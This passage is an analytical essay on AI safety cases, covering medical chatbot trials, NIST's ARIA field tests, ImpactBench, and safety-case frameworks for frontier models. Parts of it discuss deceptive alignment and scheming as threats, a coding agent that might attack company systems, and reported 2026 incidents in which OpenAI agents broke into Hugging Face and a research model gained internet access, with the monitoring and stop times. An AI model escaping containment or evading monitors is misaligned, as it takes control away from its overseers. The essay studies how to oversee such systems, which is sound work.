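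*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared the newer GPT-5.5 with two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes recommended too little care, particularly in acute cases. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) had models and junior doctors question the same simulated patient in 60 difficult cases. The doctors reached the right diagnosis 48% of the time, compared with 27% for the models, and needed 40% fewer turns.

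None of these tests involved real users. Several studies from 2026 did, though they measured something other than the choices people make about their own care:

- *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) was offered to 5,960 American adults through Google's health app. People who used an AI agent designed to prepare them for a doctor's appointment more often felt prepared than people who used a plainer chatbot. The researchers surveyed them straight after the conversation, so the study does not show whether their appointments went better.
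- Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. There was no comparison group. By the 3/*n* rule for tests without a failure, 98 conversations without a stop are consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.
- *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gave 46 doctors a model's help with skin conditions without telling them that some of its answers or citations were wrong. They became more accurate overall, but sometimes relied on the model when they should not have.

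The study of doctors is relevant to the nurses who check the invented chatbot's flagged conversations. A nurse who sees the chatbot's opinion first may be less likely to notice when it is wrong. The company should therefore test the nurses and the chatbot together, including on some conversations where the chatbot has made a mistake.

Asking users whether they like a chatbot is a poor substitute for watching what they do. In *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026), five doctors saw clear differences between three chatbots' answers to patients' questions, while ten lay people rated all three about equally well. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), some of the 572 participants discussed with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither adviser changed what they did with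 the money. Advice about a frightening symptom may well influence people more than advice about a donation, but a high satisfaction score would still not show that users called an ambulance when the chatbot advised it.

Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is probably the study closest in design to the Oxford trial. It enrolled 6,360 people and compared an AI chatbot with ordinary internet search. It finished in July 2025, so it could not have tested a 2026 model either.

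It therefore remains unknown whether the gap has narrowed. Some narrowing is likely, because part of the first loss arose when models answered before they had the facts, and developers can train models to ask for them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors reached the eventual diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's history alone in 66 of 80 cases. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) found that lay people valued a chatbot that asked questions first, even when this delayed the answer. The second loss might shrink if the chatbot gave one clear recommendation instead of a list. Both changes are easy to make, but a company would need another trial to find out whether they worked.

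### Field testing in ARIA

In the Oxford trial, participants acted out cases that doctors had written. Field testing is meant to be closer to ordinary use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes it in the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, alongside red teaming and model testing with fixed prompts. NIST describes field testing as regular use by people in "pseudo-real world conditions".

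Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe the pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning a meal and planning a trip. Each task was a proxy for something more serious. For example, a plot twist represented private or dangerous information, and a meal plan that ignored an allergy represented failures to adapt to the individual. Field testers received a general goal rather than a script. They chatted with the application until they thought they had what they needed and then answered a questionnaire, while trained annotators assessed the conversations.

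NIST (2025) gives scores for three of the applications, from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk.

| Application | Annotators' score in model testing | Annotators' score in field testing | Users' score in field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 3.06 | 1.67 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.58 | 5.00 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.56 | 2.03 |

NIST warns against comparing applications, because their tasks differed. Comparing the columns is more informative, although the annotators did not answer exactly the same questions at each level. Someone who relied on model testing would have been too optimistic about the trip planner and the television guide, and too pessimistic about the meal planner. Users of the two planners also saw less risk than the annotators did. A user may be unable to tell that a recommended recipe contains something they asked to avoid.

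These are a few example scores from a pilot, and GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* points out that ARIA does not certify products. ARIA's field tests also end with the conversation. Testers report on a questionnaire how likely they are to cook the meal, but nobody checks whether they cook it or become ill. In Weidinger and colleagues' terms, ARIA tests human interaction, and it would need to follow people for much longer to measure effects on society.

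Even very large sets of field data can omit what users did after using a system. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analyses 116,890 completed sessions on a public symptom checker in 2025. The records include what users said they would do next, but not whether they followed through.

### ImpactBench

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) try to measure effects on people at a much larger scale. They turned 26 existing benchmarks and expert proposals into 809 metrics of good or bad model behaviour, such as helping a student reason towards an answer or doing the student's work without explanation. A language model plays a teenager or an adult in a six-turn conversation with the model under test, and another language model judges the transcript.

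The researchers tested ten models in 48,540 conversations, six per metric for each model. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. The majority of human experts agreed with the judge on 83.3% of the verdicts they reviewed.

Testing with conversations of several turns is better than testing with single questions because some harms develop gradually. For example, a model that agrees with a user every time may reinforce a delusion, even though agreeing once may just be polite. The public can also inspect the transcripts behind each score, and clinicians or teachers can propose metrics without knowing how to program.

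But no people take part in the conversations, so ImpactBench measures how models behave and not what happens to people. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that researchers must eventually connect these behaviours to human outcomes. The Oxford trial gives good reason to doubt that simulated users will show which models do the most harm. A safety case could cite a poor ImpactBench score as a reason to investigate, but a good score would be weak evidence that users were safe.

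### An effect that appears only in a group

Some effects on society are invisible in any single conversation. Weidinger and colleagues cite an experiment by the economists Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, who asked people to write very short stories and let some of them get ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were also more similar to one another than the stories people wrote alone.

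Doshi and Hauser could measure the loss because they compared whole collections of stories. Testing each story separately would have shown only the benefit. They also had a control group because they decided who could use the model.

Something similar could happen with medical advice. Suppose 1,000 people have the same unusual illness and see different doctors, each of whom has a 5% chance of missing it. If the doctors' mistakes are independent, about 50 people will get the wrong advice, and the number will rarely be above 65. Now suppose all 1,000 use the same chatbot, and there is a 5% chance that it misses this illness in everyone. The average is still 50, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000. If a trial reported only the average miss rate, the doctors and the chatbot would look equally safe, even though a health service can cope with 50 late diagnoses much more easily than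 with 1,000.

### Why effects on society are hard to attribute

Outside an experiment, there may be no control group. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Comparing these users with everyone else would not isolate the effect of chatbots, because they may be sicker, younger or less able to get a medical appointment.

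A health service could create a control group by introducing the chatbot in some regions before others, in random order. Suppose that emergency visits in a region typically vary by σ = 5% from week to week, and that the chatbot raises them by δ = 1%. To have about an 80% chance of detecting the change, the service would need roughly

*n* = 16 × (σ / δ)²

region-weeks of data with the chatbot and as many without. That comes to 400, or 20 regions of each kind for 20 weeks. This assumes that weeks vary independently, which an outbreak of flu would upset, but a national health service could manage a study of this size.

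Each company's effect is harder to detect when several companies contribute to the total. If ten equally popular chatbots together raised visits by 1%, each would add 0.1%. To detect its own contribution, a company would need 40,000 region-weeks, which would take 38 years with 20 regions of each kind. All ten companies could truthfully report finding no effect while the health service handled 1% more visits.

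When several AI systems contribute to the same harm, there may be no single correct way to divide it among them. In a simple model of a clinic with one doctor and patients who arrive at random, the average number of people waiting or being treated is ρ / (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the time that the doctor is busy. At 90%, this is 9 people. Suppose one chatbot sends enough extra patients to raise ρ to 92.5%, and a second chatbot then sends the same number, which raises it to 95%. The average rises from 9 to about 12 after the first and to 19 after the second. The second chatbot appears to have added twice as many people, but the reverse would be true if they had launched in the opposite order, so better data would not settle which company caused the queue.

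Harms that develop slowly are even harder to test for. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of the link between social media and teenage eating disorders, which people suspected long before anyone had evidence for it. Evidence could be just as slow to arrive if people gradually lost the habit of judging their own symptoms, and a company may have replaced its model several times by then. Even the Oxford trial, which measured an immediate effect, appeared nearly 16 months after its last participant had finished, when the models it tested were already obsolete.

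People may also disagree about what to measure. A rise in clinic visits could mean that the chatbot is frightening healthy people, or that it is identifying sick people who used to stay at home. The problem affects far simpler judgements too. When ARIA's annotators considered whether an application had broken its rules on matters such as plot spoilers, they answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. Training and clearer definitions can reduce such disagreement, but they can't settle how many unnecessary visits are worth one life saved. Weidinger and colleagues want legitimate public processes to set such thresholds.

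### How much one developer can answer for

A single developer's safety case cannot cover the total effect of AI on a health service, because no developer controls or can measure that total. Developers still cannot leave society out altogether. The invented company cannot measure how its chatbot changes the length of queues, but it can count the users it sends to clinics and telephone a sample to find out how many went and what the doctor said. This lets it measure how much the chatbot adds to demand, even when it cannot measure its share of any harm.

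The health service could use these counts the way environmental regulators use pollution limits. It could decide how many extra visits it can absorb, divide that total among the companies, and require each to stay within its share. Each company would then have a claim it could support with evidence, and somebody would be responsible for the total. This would work only if the service could identify the companies and compel them to take part, and the counts may miss people who describe their symptoms to a general-purpose chatbot at home.

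Outside evaluators could check such claims. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an evaluator's findings should apply only within a stated boundary. The evaluator would record the version, users and setting covered, and anything left out. A favourable finding about the chatbot in one hospital would not automatically apply to another hospital or to an updated model. The paper also proposes that verification continue after deployment, using incident reports and data from actual use.

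American lawmakers have mostly focused on other risks. Kalkar and colleagues report that Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, but those audits concern catastrophic risks. California passed a law in September 2026 to recognise independent evaluators, but it does not require companies to use them. Neither law would require anyone to check whether a symptom chatbot was lengthening queues.

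### Public monitoring and societal resilience

Public bodies can look for effects that no company could detect alone. For example, emergency departments could ask every patient whether they had consulted a chatbot, which one, and what it had advised. Over a year, a national health service might notice that people with a particular illness were arriving late after using any of several chatbots. Medicines regulators already collect reports of suspected side effects after a drug goes on sale, for much the same reason. Such reports don't prove that a product caused the harm, but researchers can use them to decide what to investigate.

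The other approach is to make society better able to withstand harm from any AI system. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and urge governments to reform institutions. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on the technology. If they are right, institutions have some time to adapt.

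An advantage of resilience is that nobody needs to work out who is to blame. In the simple model of the clinic, two chatbots raised the number of patients waiting or being treated from 9 to 19. Adding about 6% to the clinic's capacity would bring the number back to 9, without anyone having to study which chatbot sent which patients. The extra capacity would also help during a flu outbreak and protect patients from chatbots whose makers never wrote a safety case.

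Adding health service capacity also has drawbacks. The public would pay for it while the companies kept the revenue, unless the government charged them. Companies might also take less care if they expected the health service to absorb their mistakes. Extra capacity helps only people who reach the service. A larger clinic would do nothing for the man who went to bed with a violent headache because a chatbot had reassured him, so the company would still have to deal with that risk. The company could count spare capacity as protection for other patients only where it had evidence that the capacity existed, and a government's plan to build more clinics would not be enough evidence.

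## Writing a safety argument that covers people and organisations

Test results, user trials and staffing records support a safety case only when someone has written down why they show that the system is acceptably safe. Interest in writing such arguments for frontier AI has grown since about 2024. The first ones were almost entirely about the model. Some newer ones also cover the company that trains it and the people who use it, which makes them harder to write and to check.

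### The first arguments and their critics

Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for a model that anyone with a free online account could use. The developer would claim that the model had less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that killed at least 1,000 people. Experts would decide which capabilities could lead to such an event, and tests would show that the model lacked them.

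No developer could check the main claim by observing the model in use, because by the 3/*n* rule that would take about 30 million years of use without such an event. The argument therefore depends on whether the experts picked the right capabilities and whether the tests would have detected them. The developer would also allow for a year of expected improvements in the software and prompts that people use with the model, and would need a new safety case once improvements exceeded that allowance.

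In the sketch, an AI assistant monitors how people use the model and reports suspected violations to a member of staff. The developer never has to show that the member of staff reads the reports, because it argues that the model is incapable of causing the disaster. Buhl and colleagues offered the sketch only as an illustration and did not claim that such a case would be good enough.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise developers' whole approach, which they say is to call a model safe because they tested the finished product and found nothing wrong. An aircraft maker also runs tests, for example to see what happens when a bird hits a propeller, but it bases its safety case mainly on the decisions its engineers made throughout the design. An AI developer should likewise have to explain what it did during training to limit dangerous capabilities, and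 whether its managers considered the risks of a new kind of model before building it.

Developers can fairly reply that nobody can explain why a training method makes a model behave well as confidently as aircraft engineers can explain why a wing bears its load. A record of careful decisions is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for an aircraft, and developers have to rely more on tests. Buhl and colleagues used release as their main example, but also wrote that safety cases could inform a decision to begin training.

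However, the same reply is a reason to examine the organisation. If tests can miss what a model can do, the public depends more on the people who watch the model and can stop it. Feakins and colleagues make a similar point in criticising a paper by Hilton and colleagues, which they read as implying that arguments about organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems.

Their own worked example extends the boundary in time but does little to extend it to staff and managers. Its main claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophe. It covers two ways the system might do so: by helping people make weapons of mass destruction, or through deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims. For each, the argument covers controls during development, at release and afterwards.

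### How OpenAI moved its boundary in 2026

OpenAI's published documents from 2026 gradually covered more of the company's own work. In May, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applied its process for assessing the gravest risks to released models, but to internal models only in some cases.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that a model trained for long tasks, while in use by a limited number of staff, failed in ways that the company's tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access. This supports Feakins and colleagues' criticism, because a safety case that relied on the original tests would have been wrong.

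By September, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI had gone further. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability adds complexity. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigations.

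In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company handles a model during research, during internal use and after release, and how it responds to incidents. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, a model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

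During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm. After release, it relies more on the model's own behaviour, on filters that block dangerous requests and on investigating suspicious users. An internal advisory group may check the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

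This answers much of the criticism about development and includes some of OpenAI's people and procedures as well as its models. But OpenAI wrote the standard and mostly reviews itself. All three stages concern what OpenAI does, so a company that builds a product on one of OpenAI's models would still have to make an argument about its own staff and customers.

### A boundary statement for a robot company

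In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through this problem for RobotCorp, a fictional firm that makes robots that share a workspace with people, for example in car factories. Its chief executive wants programmers to use an AI coding agent, based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5, to write the robots' software faster and more cheaply. A team of four spent 12 weeks playing the people who would write the safety case and those who would decide on it.

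The team first tried to reuse a real safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). That argument relied on Google's own oversight, which customers do not get with the model. Reviewers also took "severe harm" to mean losses of more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million.

RobotCorp then limited the agent to its product development team and wrote a new boundary statement.

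| Inside the boundary | Relied on but not assured |
|---|---|
| The agent as RobotCorp has set it up, with its surrounding software and permissions | The basic agent as Google supplies it |
| Controls on the code that the agent writes | The internet and the wider network |
| Changes to the robots that limit the harm if bad code reaches them | RobotCorp's corporate functions |
| Monitoring for attacks by the agent on the company's other computer systems | Laws and regulators |
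| | The person who makes the decision |

The main claim is also limited to three months. If RobotCorp moved to a newer version of Gemini, it would have to check that version before letting Gemini add code to products again.

Barrett and colleagues could not make a safety case for the original plan until they widened the system boundary, although a narrow boundary usually makes a case easier to write. They enlarged the system to include the software development process, the way the company learns from mistakes and the robots' surroundings, and each addition let them add another safeguard. The wider boundary was not the only reason the case became feasible, because they also made the decision easier. The chief executive would approve only more spending on controls and evidence, not the use of the agent.

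Most of the entries are sensible. RobotCorp can restrict what the agent can do, but it had no part in training the model. The doubtful entries are the corporate functions and the decision-maker. The chief executive wants faster and cheaper software, and if that pressure led programmers to approve code they had not read, the cause would lie outside the boundary. Barrett and colleagues separately ask for proof that the decision-maker understands the safety case, but someone who understands it perfectly can still be under pressure to meet a deadline.

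The team also listed as an open problem that employees might change their behaviour as they got used to the agent. When it compared its argument with British advice on disloyal employees, it found that it had not considered whether the agent might influence the staff. The exercise shows how to state a boundary, but it does not show whether the robots would be safe, because RobotCorp is fictional and the team gathered no evidence that the new controls would work.

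### How the BIG argument connects ethics, systems and models

RobotCorp's boundary statement lists what the argument covers, but the author still has to connect claims about people with claims about software. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structure for connecting them, developed at the University of York. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument weighs safety against other values such as privacy and fairness, an integrated one links social and technical claims, and a grounded one uses established safety practice, such as starting from hazards.

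The argument runs from the top down:

1. **Ethics.** The author argues that the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's freedom are fairly distributed among everyone the system affects. This rules out, for example, a system in which one group bears risk and gets no benefit.
2. **The system.** The author argues that the whole system, including the people who operate it, is safe enough throughout its life, both within the conditions it was designed for and outside them. The author identifies hazardous scenarios and turns each into safety requirements.
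3. **The model.** For a model built for one purpose, the author argues that it meets the requirements passed down from the system. For a general-purpose model, the author argues either that it lacks a dangerous capability or that controls reduce the risk enough.

One of Habli and colleagues' examples is a model that recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some of the drugs raise blood pressure, and a sudden change in their dose can cause dangerously low pressure or an irregular heartbeat. Recognising this hazard takes medical knowledge rather than computer science. The researchers defined a sudden change as more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive doses.

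In 2,160 cases, clinicians made a large change from one dose to the next 60 times, or 3% of the time. The model recommended one 756 times, or 35%. The researchers then gave the model information about how far each dose differed from the last, added a penalty for large changes and retrained it. The retrained model recommended a large change in 170 of the same cases, or 8%.

A reader can trace this chain from the patient's blood pressure to a term in the training formula and back. The new rate is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate, and the model's developers cannot settle whether that is acceptable. The answer depends on how often doctors would notice a bad recommendation, which belongs in the system argument, and on whether patients benefit enough to justify the risk, which belongs in the ethical argument. The researchers compared recommendations for existing cases, so the figures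 do not show whether patients would do better.

Placing safety under a broader ethical claim could let a company argue that its chatbot's convenience outweighs a few more missed emergencies. Habli and colleagues would probably answer that companies make such trade-offs anyway, and that written ones are easier to challenge. That seems right, provided the people who bear the risk get to read them.

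The larger weakness is that Habli and colleagues illustrate each part of the argument with a different system, including a robot that helps people dress and a satellite that detects wildfires. They do not take one system through every level, and they call for case studies that do. The part on general-purpose models is the least developed. It adapts work by other researchers that Habli and colleagues describe as preliminary and not yet independently examined.

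### An argument for the symptom chatbot

The invented symptom chatbot can serve as a small example of an argument that covers a model, people and two organisations. Suppose the company and the health service write the safety case together, starting with a boundary statement like RobotCorp's:

- **Inside:** the chatbot as the company has set it up, its adult users until they reach care or decide against it, the nurses who check flagged conversations, and the health service's decisions about how many callers to send.
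- **Relied on but not assured:** the language model as its maker supplies it, the telephone network, and the treatment that patients get in hospital.
- **Out of scope:** children, and people who use other chatbots.
- **Valid for:** six months, or until anyone changes the model, the wording of the advice or the rules for sending callers.

The main claim is that the chatbot is acceptably safe for the adults the health service sends to it. "Acceptably safe" means people with emergencies get emergency care at least as reliably as they would through the telephone line, and other patients do not wait longer for ambulances. Comparing a new system with the one it replaces avoids having to invent a threshold for acceptable safety. In Habli and colleagues' wildfire example, the satellite system must raise no more false alarms than the existing alert service, which averages 52 a month.

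Four claims support the main one.

| Claim | Evidence | Likely weakness | A finding that would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The model** recommends an ambulance in an emergency at least as often as telephone staff do, even when the user leaves out a symptom. | Tests on past calls in which a hospital later confirmed the diagnosis, with some symptoms removed | The callers spoke to a person who drew them out, while chatbot users type alone. | The model misses more of these emergencies than the telephone staff did. |
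| **Users** with an emergency act on the advice. | A randomised trial against the telephone line, then calls to real users the next day | People in a trial are not frightened, and those who don't answer the next day may be the ones in hospital. | People who used the telephone line seek emergency care more often. |
| **The provider's monitoring** works: a nurse reads every flagged conversation within ten minutes and can switch the chatbot off. | Time-stamped logs, shift records and unannounced drills | Most of the logs come from quiet days. | Nurses fall an hour behind in a busy week, or a nurse in a drill waits for a manager's permission. |
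| **The health service** sends more callers only when it has the results for the previous group and ambulance waits are under an hour. | Dated decisions, hospital records and ambulance waiting times | The health service collects the evidence about itself, and hospital records arrive late. | It increases the number of callers before the results are in. |

The author must then explain why the four claims are enough. The explanation might be that the model gives the right advice, users follow it, nurses catch some of the mistakes, and the health service keeps the number of callers small until it knows how many mistakes remain.

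Writing this down shows that the nurses would probably not see the conversation with the man who typed "bad headache since lunch". They read only flagged conversations, and he mentioned nothing alarming. His safety would then depend on whether the chatbot asks about his neck. Suppose the model misses 5% of emergencies and the nurses catch 90% of the misses they see. Then 0.5% of emergencies would get through if the software flagged every miss, and 2.75% would if it flagged half of them.

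The explanation also assumes that the safeguards do not all fail at the same time. But a flu outbreak that overwhelmed the nurses would also slow the ambulances. The safety case therefore needs another rule, such as sending no new callers to the chatbot while more than 30 conversations are waiting for a nurse.

The claim about users will be the hardest to support. In the Oxford trial, the models did far better alone than people did when using them, so the company cannot infer the claim about users from the claim about the model. Direct evidence takes a long time to collect. To show that fewer than 1% of emergencies end without emergency care, the company would need about 300 emergencies in a row without a failure. If 1% of users have an emergency, it would have to follow up about 30,000 people. At launch, the company would have to support the claim with a trial that uses acted cases, and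 the safety case should give a date by which follow-up data will replace the trial results.

### What counts as evidence about an organisation

Two of the chatbot's four claims are about organisations. A written policy is the easiest evidence to supply for such claims, but usually the weakest. Habli and colleagues describe how nurses in intensive care give drugs through a drip. The standard procedure suggests that a nurse should always have a written prescription first. In an emergency, or when doctors are busy, a doctor may instruct the nurse verbally and write the prescription later.

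Someone who read only the procedure would misunderstand how the ward works and might make it less safe. For example, software that refused to continue without an electronic prescription would enforce the written rule but could delay an urgent drug. A policy shows what managers wanted when they wrote it, so an author needs records of what staff actually did, preferably on difficult days.

A record of who logged in is better evidence of staffing than a roster, which is only a plan. Averages can also mislead. If ten nurses are usually on duty but only four on Sunday nights, the safety case should report the Sunday night figure.

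Authority to stop is harder to demonstrate. A job description may allow any nurse to switch the chatbot off, but a nurse who has never seen anyone do it may not dare. It would be much better evidence if a nurse had switched it off on a busy day, turned out to be wrong and suffered no penalty. OpenAI's pauses are evidence of this kind. After a research model gained limited internet access on 20 September 2026, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, which must have been expensive. This shows that OpenAI will stop after a clear breach of its controls. It is weaker evidence that the company would stop on a mere suspicion just before a launch.

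Drills can test how people respond to emergencies that have not yet happened, but a few drills give little evidence. If ten unannounced drills all go well, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%. The chatbot company could get more evidence by mixing staged emergencies in with the real flagged conversations. If it staged forty a month, or 480 a year, and nurses dealt with all of them in time, the failure rate would probably be below about 0.6%. The nurses would have to know that some conversations were staged, but not which ones, and the staged cases must never delay the response to a real one.

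Response times are among the best evidence if the author states when timing starts. OpenAI can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and 日本時事新聞 explains that this does not depend on whether researchers built a stop function into their own programs. In the 20 September incident, the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to check it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job two and a half hours later. A safety case that quoted only the 35 seconds would leave out almost all the time in which harm could occur.

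Companies can also choose which times to report, so outsiders need access to the original records and staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols provide for discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a way to settle disputes. An assessor could ask employees when one of them last stopped a training run and what happened afterwards. The value of the answers will depend on how freely employees can speak and how much the assessors can publish.

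### Whether a safety case is the right vehicle

All this work assumes that writing a safety case makes a system safer, which some safety experts doubt. Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and interpret doubtful evidence in its favour. She also argued that safety cases can turn into paperwork that takes up engineers' time without changing the design.

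Confirmation bias can make an unsafe system look safe. Suppose an unsafe chatbot has an even chance of passing any one trial. A company that runs five trials and reports only the best has a 97% chance of being able to report a pass. The staff need not be lying, since they might sincerely believe that something went wrong with the trials the chatbot failed.

Many supporters of safety cases agree that the cases can become mere paperwork. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise, as the Nimrod's did, and Feakins and colleagues warn against "paper safety". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom they cite, thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead.

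Peter Wilkinson, a former offshore safety regulator, has defended safety cases by pointing out that offshore accident rates improved after the cases became compulsory. This is the right sort of evidence because it concerns accidents, not whether people found the documents useful. But it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to safety cases. Britain also moved offshore safety to a different regulator after Piper Alpha, and the disaster itself gave companies reason to be more careful, whatever the law required.

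Disasters are also too rare to settle the matter. If one had occurred every 20 years on average, there would be a 37% chance of going 20 years without one even if nothing had changed. Smaller accidents are common enough to count, but a platform can reduce falls and crushed fingers without becoming any less likely to explode. Gas leaks would be a better measure, since they can lead to explosions.

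Habli and colleagues, who themselves develop methods for writing safety cases, conclude that industries adopt them because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. Leveson's charges and Wilkinson's defence are therefore both reasonable, but neither side has the comparison it needs between similar companies with and without safety cases.

A wide boundary makes both of Leveson's problems worse. A company can fix a set of model tests in advance and publish every result, but to support a claim about its own management, it can easily pick favourable evidence from hundreds of meetings, policies and interviews. Each added organisation also makes the safety case longer, and most readers will not finish it.

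But Greenblatt's alternative, gathering evidence without writing the argument, would have missed the chatbot's most important flaw. The company could have collected excellent data on how quickly nurses read flagged conversations without having to explain how those nurses protected a man whose conversation was never flagged. That explanation is worth writing even if most of the rest of the document is not.

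The company can limit confirmation bias by agreeing with the health service before any trial begins which findings would overturn each claim. It should also pay a few people who gain nothing from the launch to argue that the chatbot is unsafe, and give them the same logs and access to staff. Whoever approves the launch should read their argument alongside the company's.
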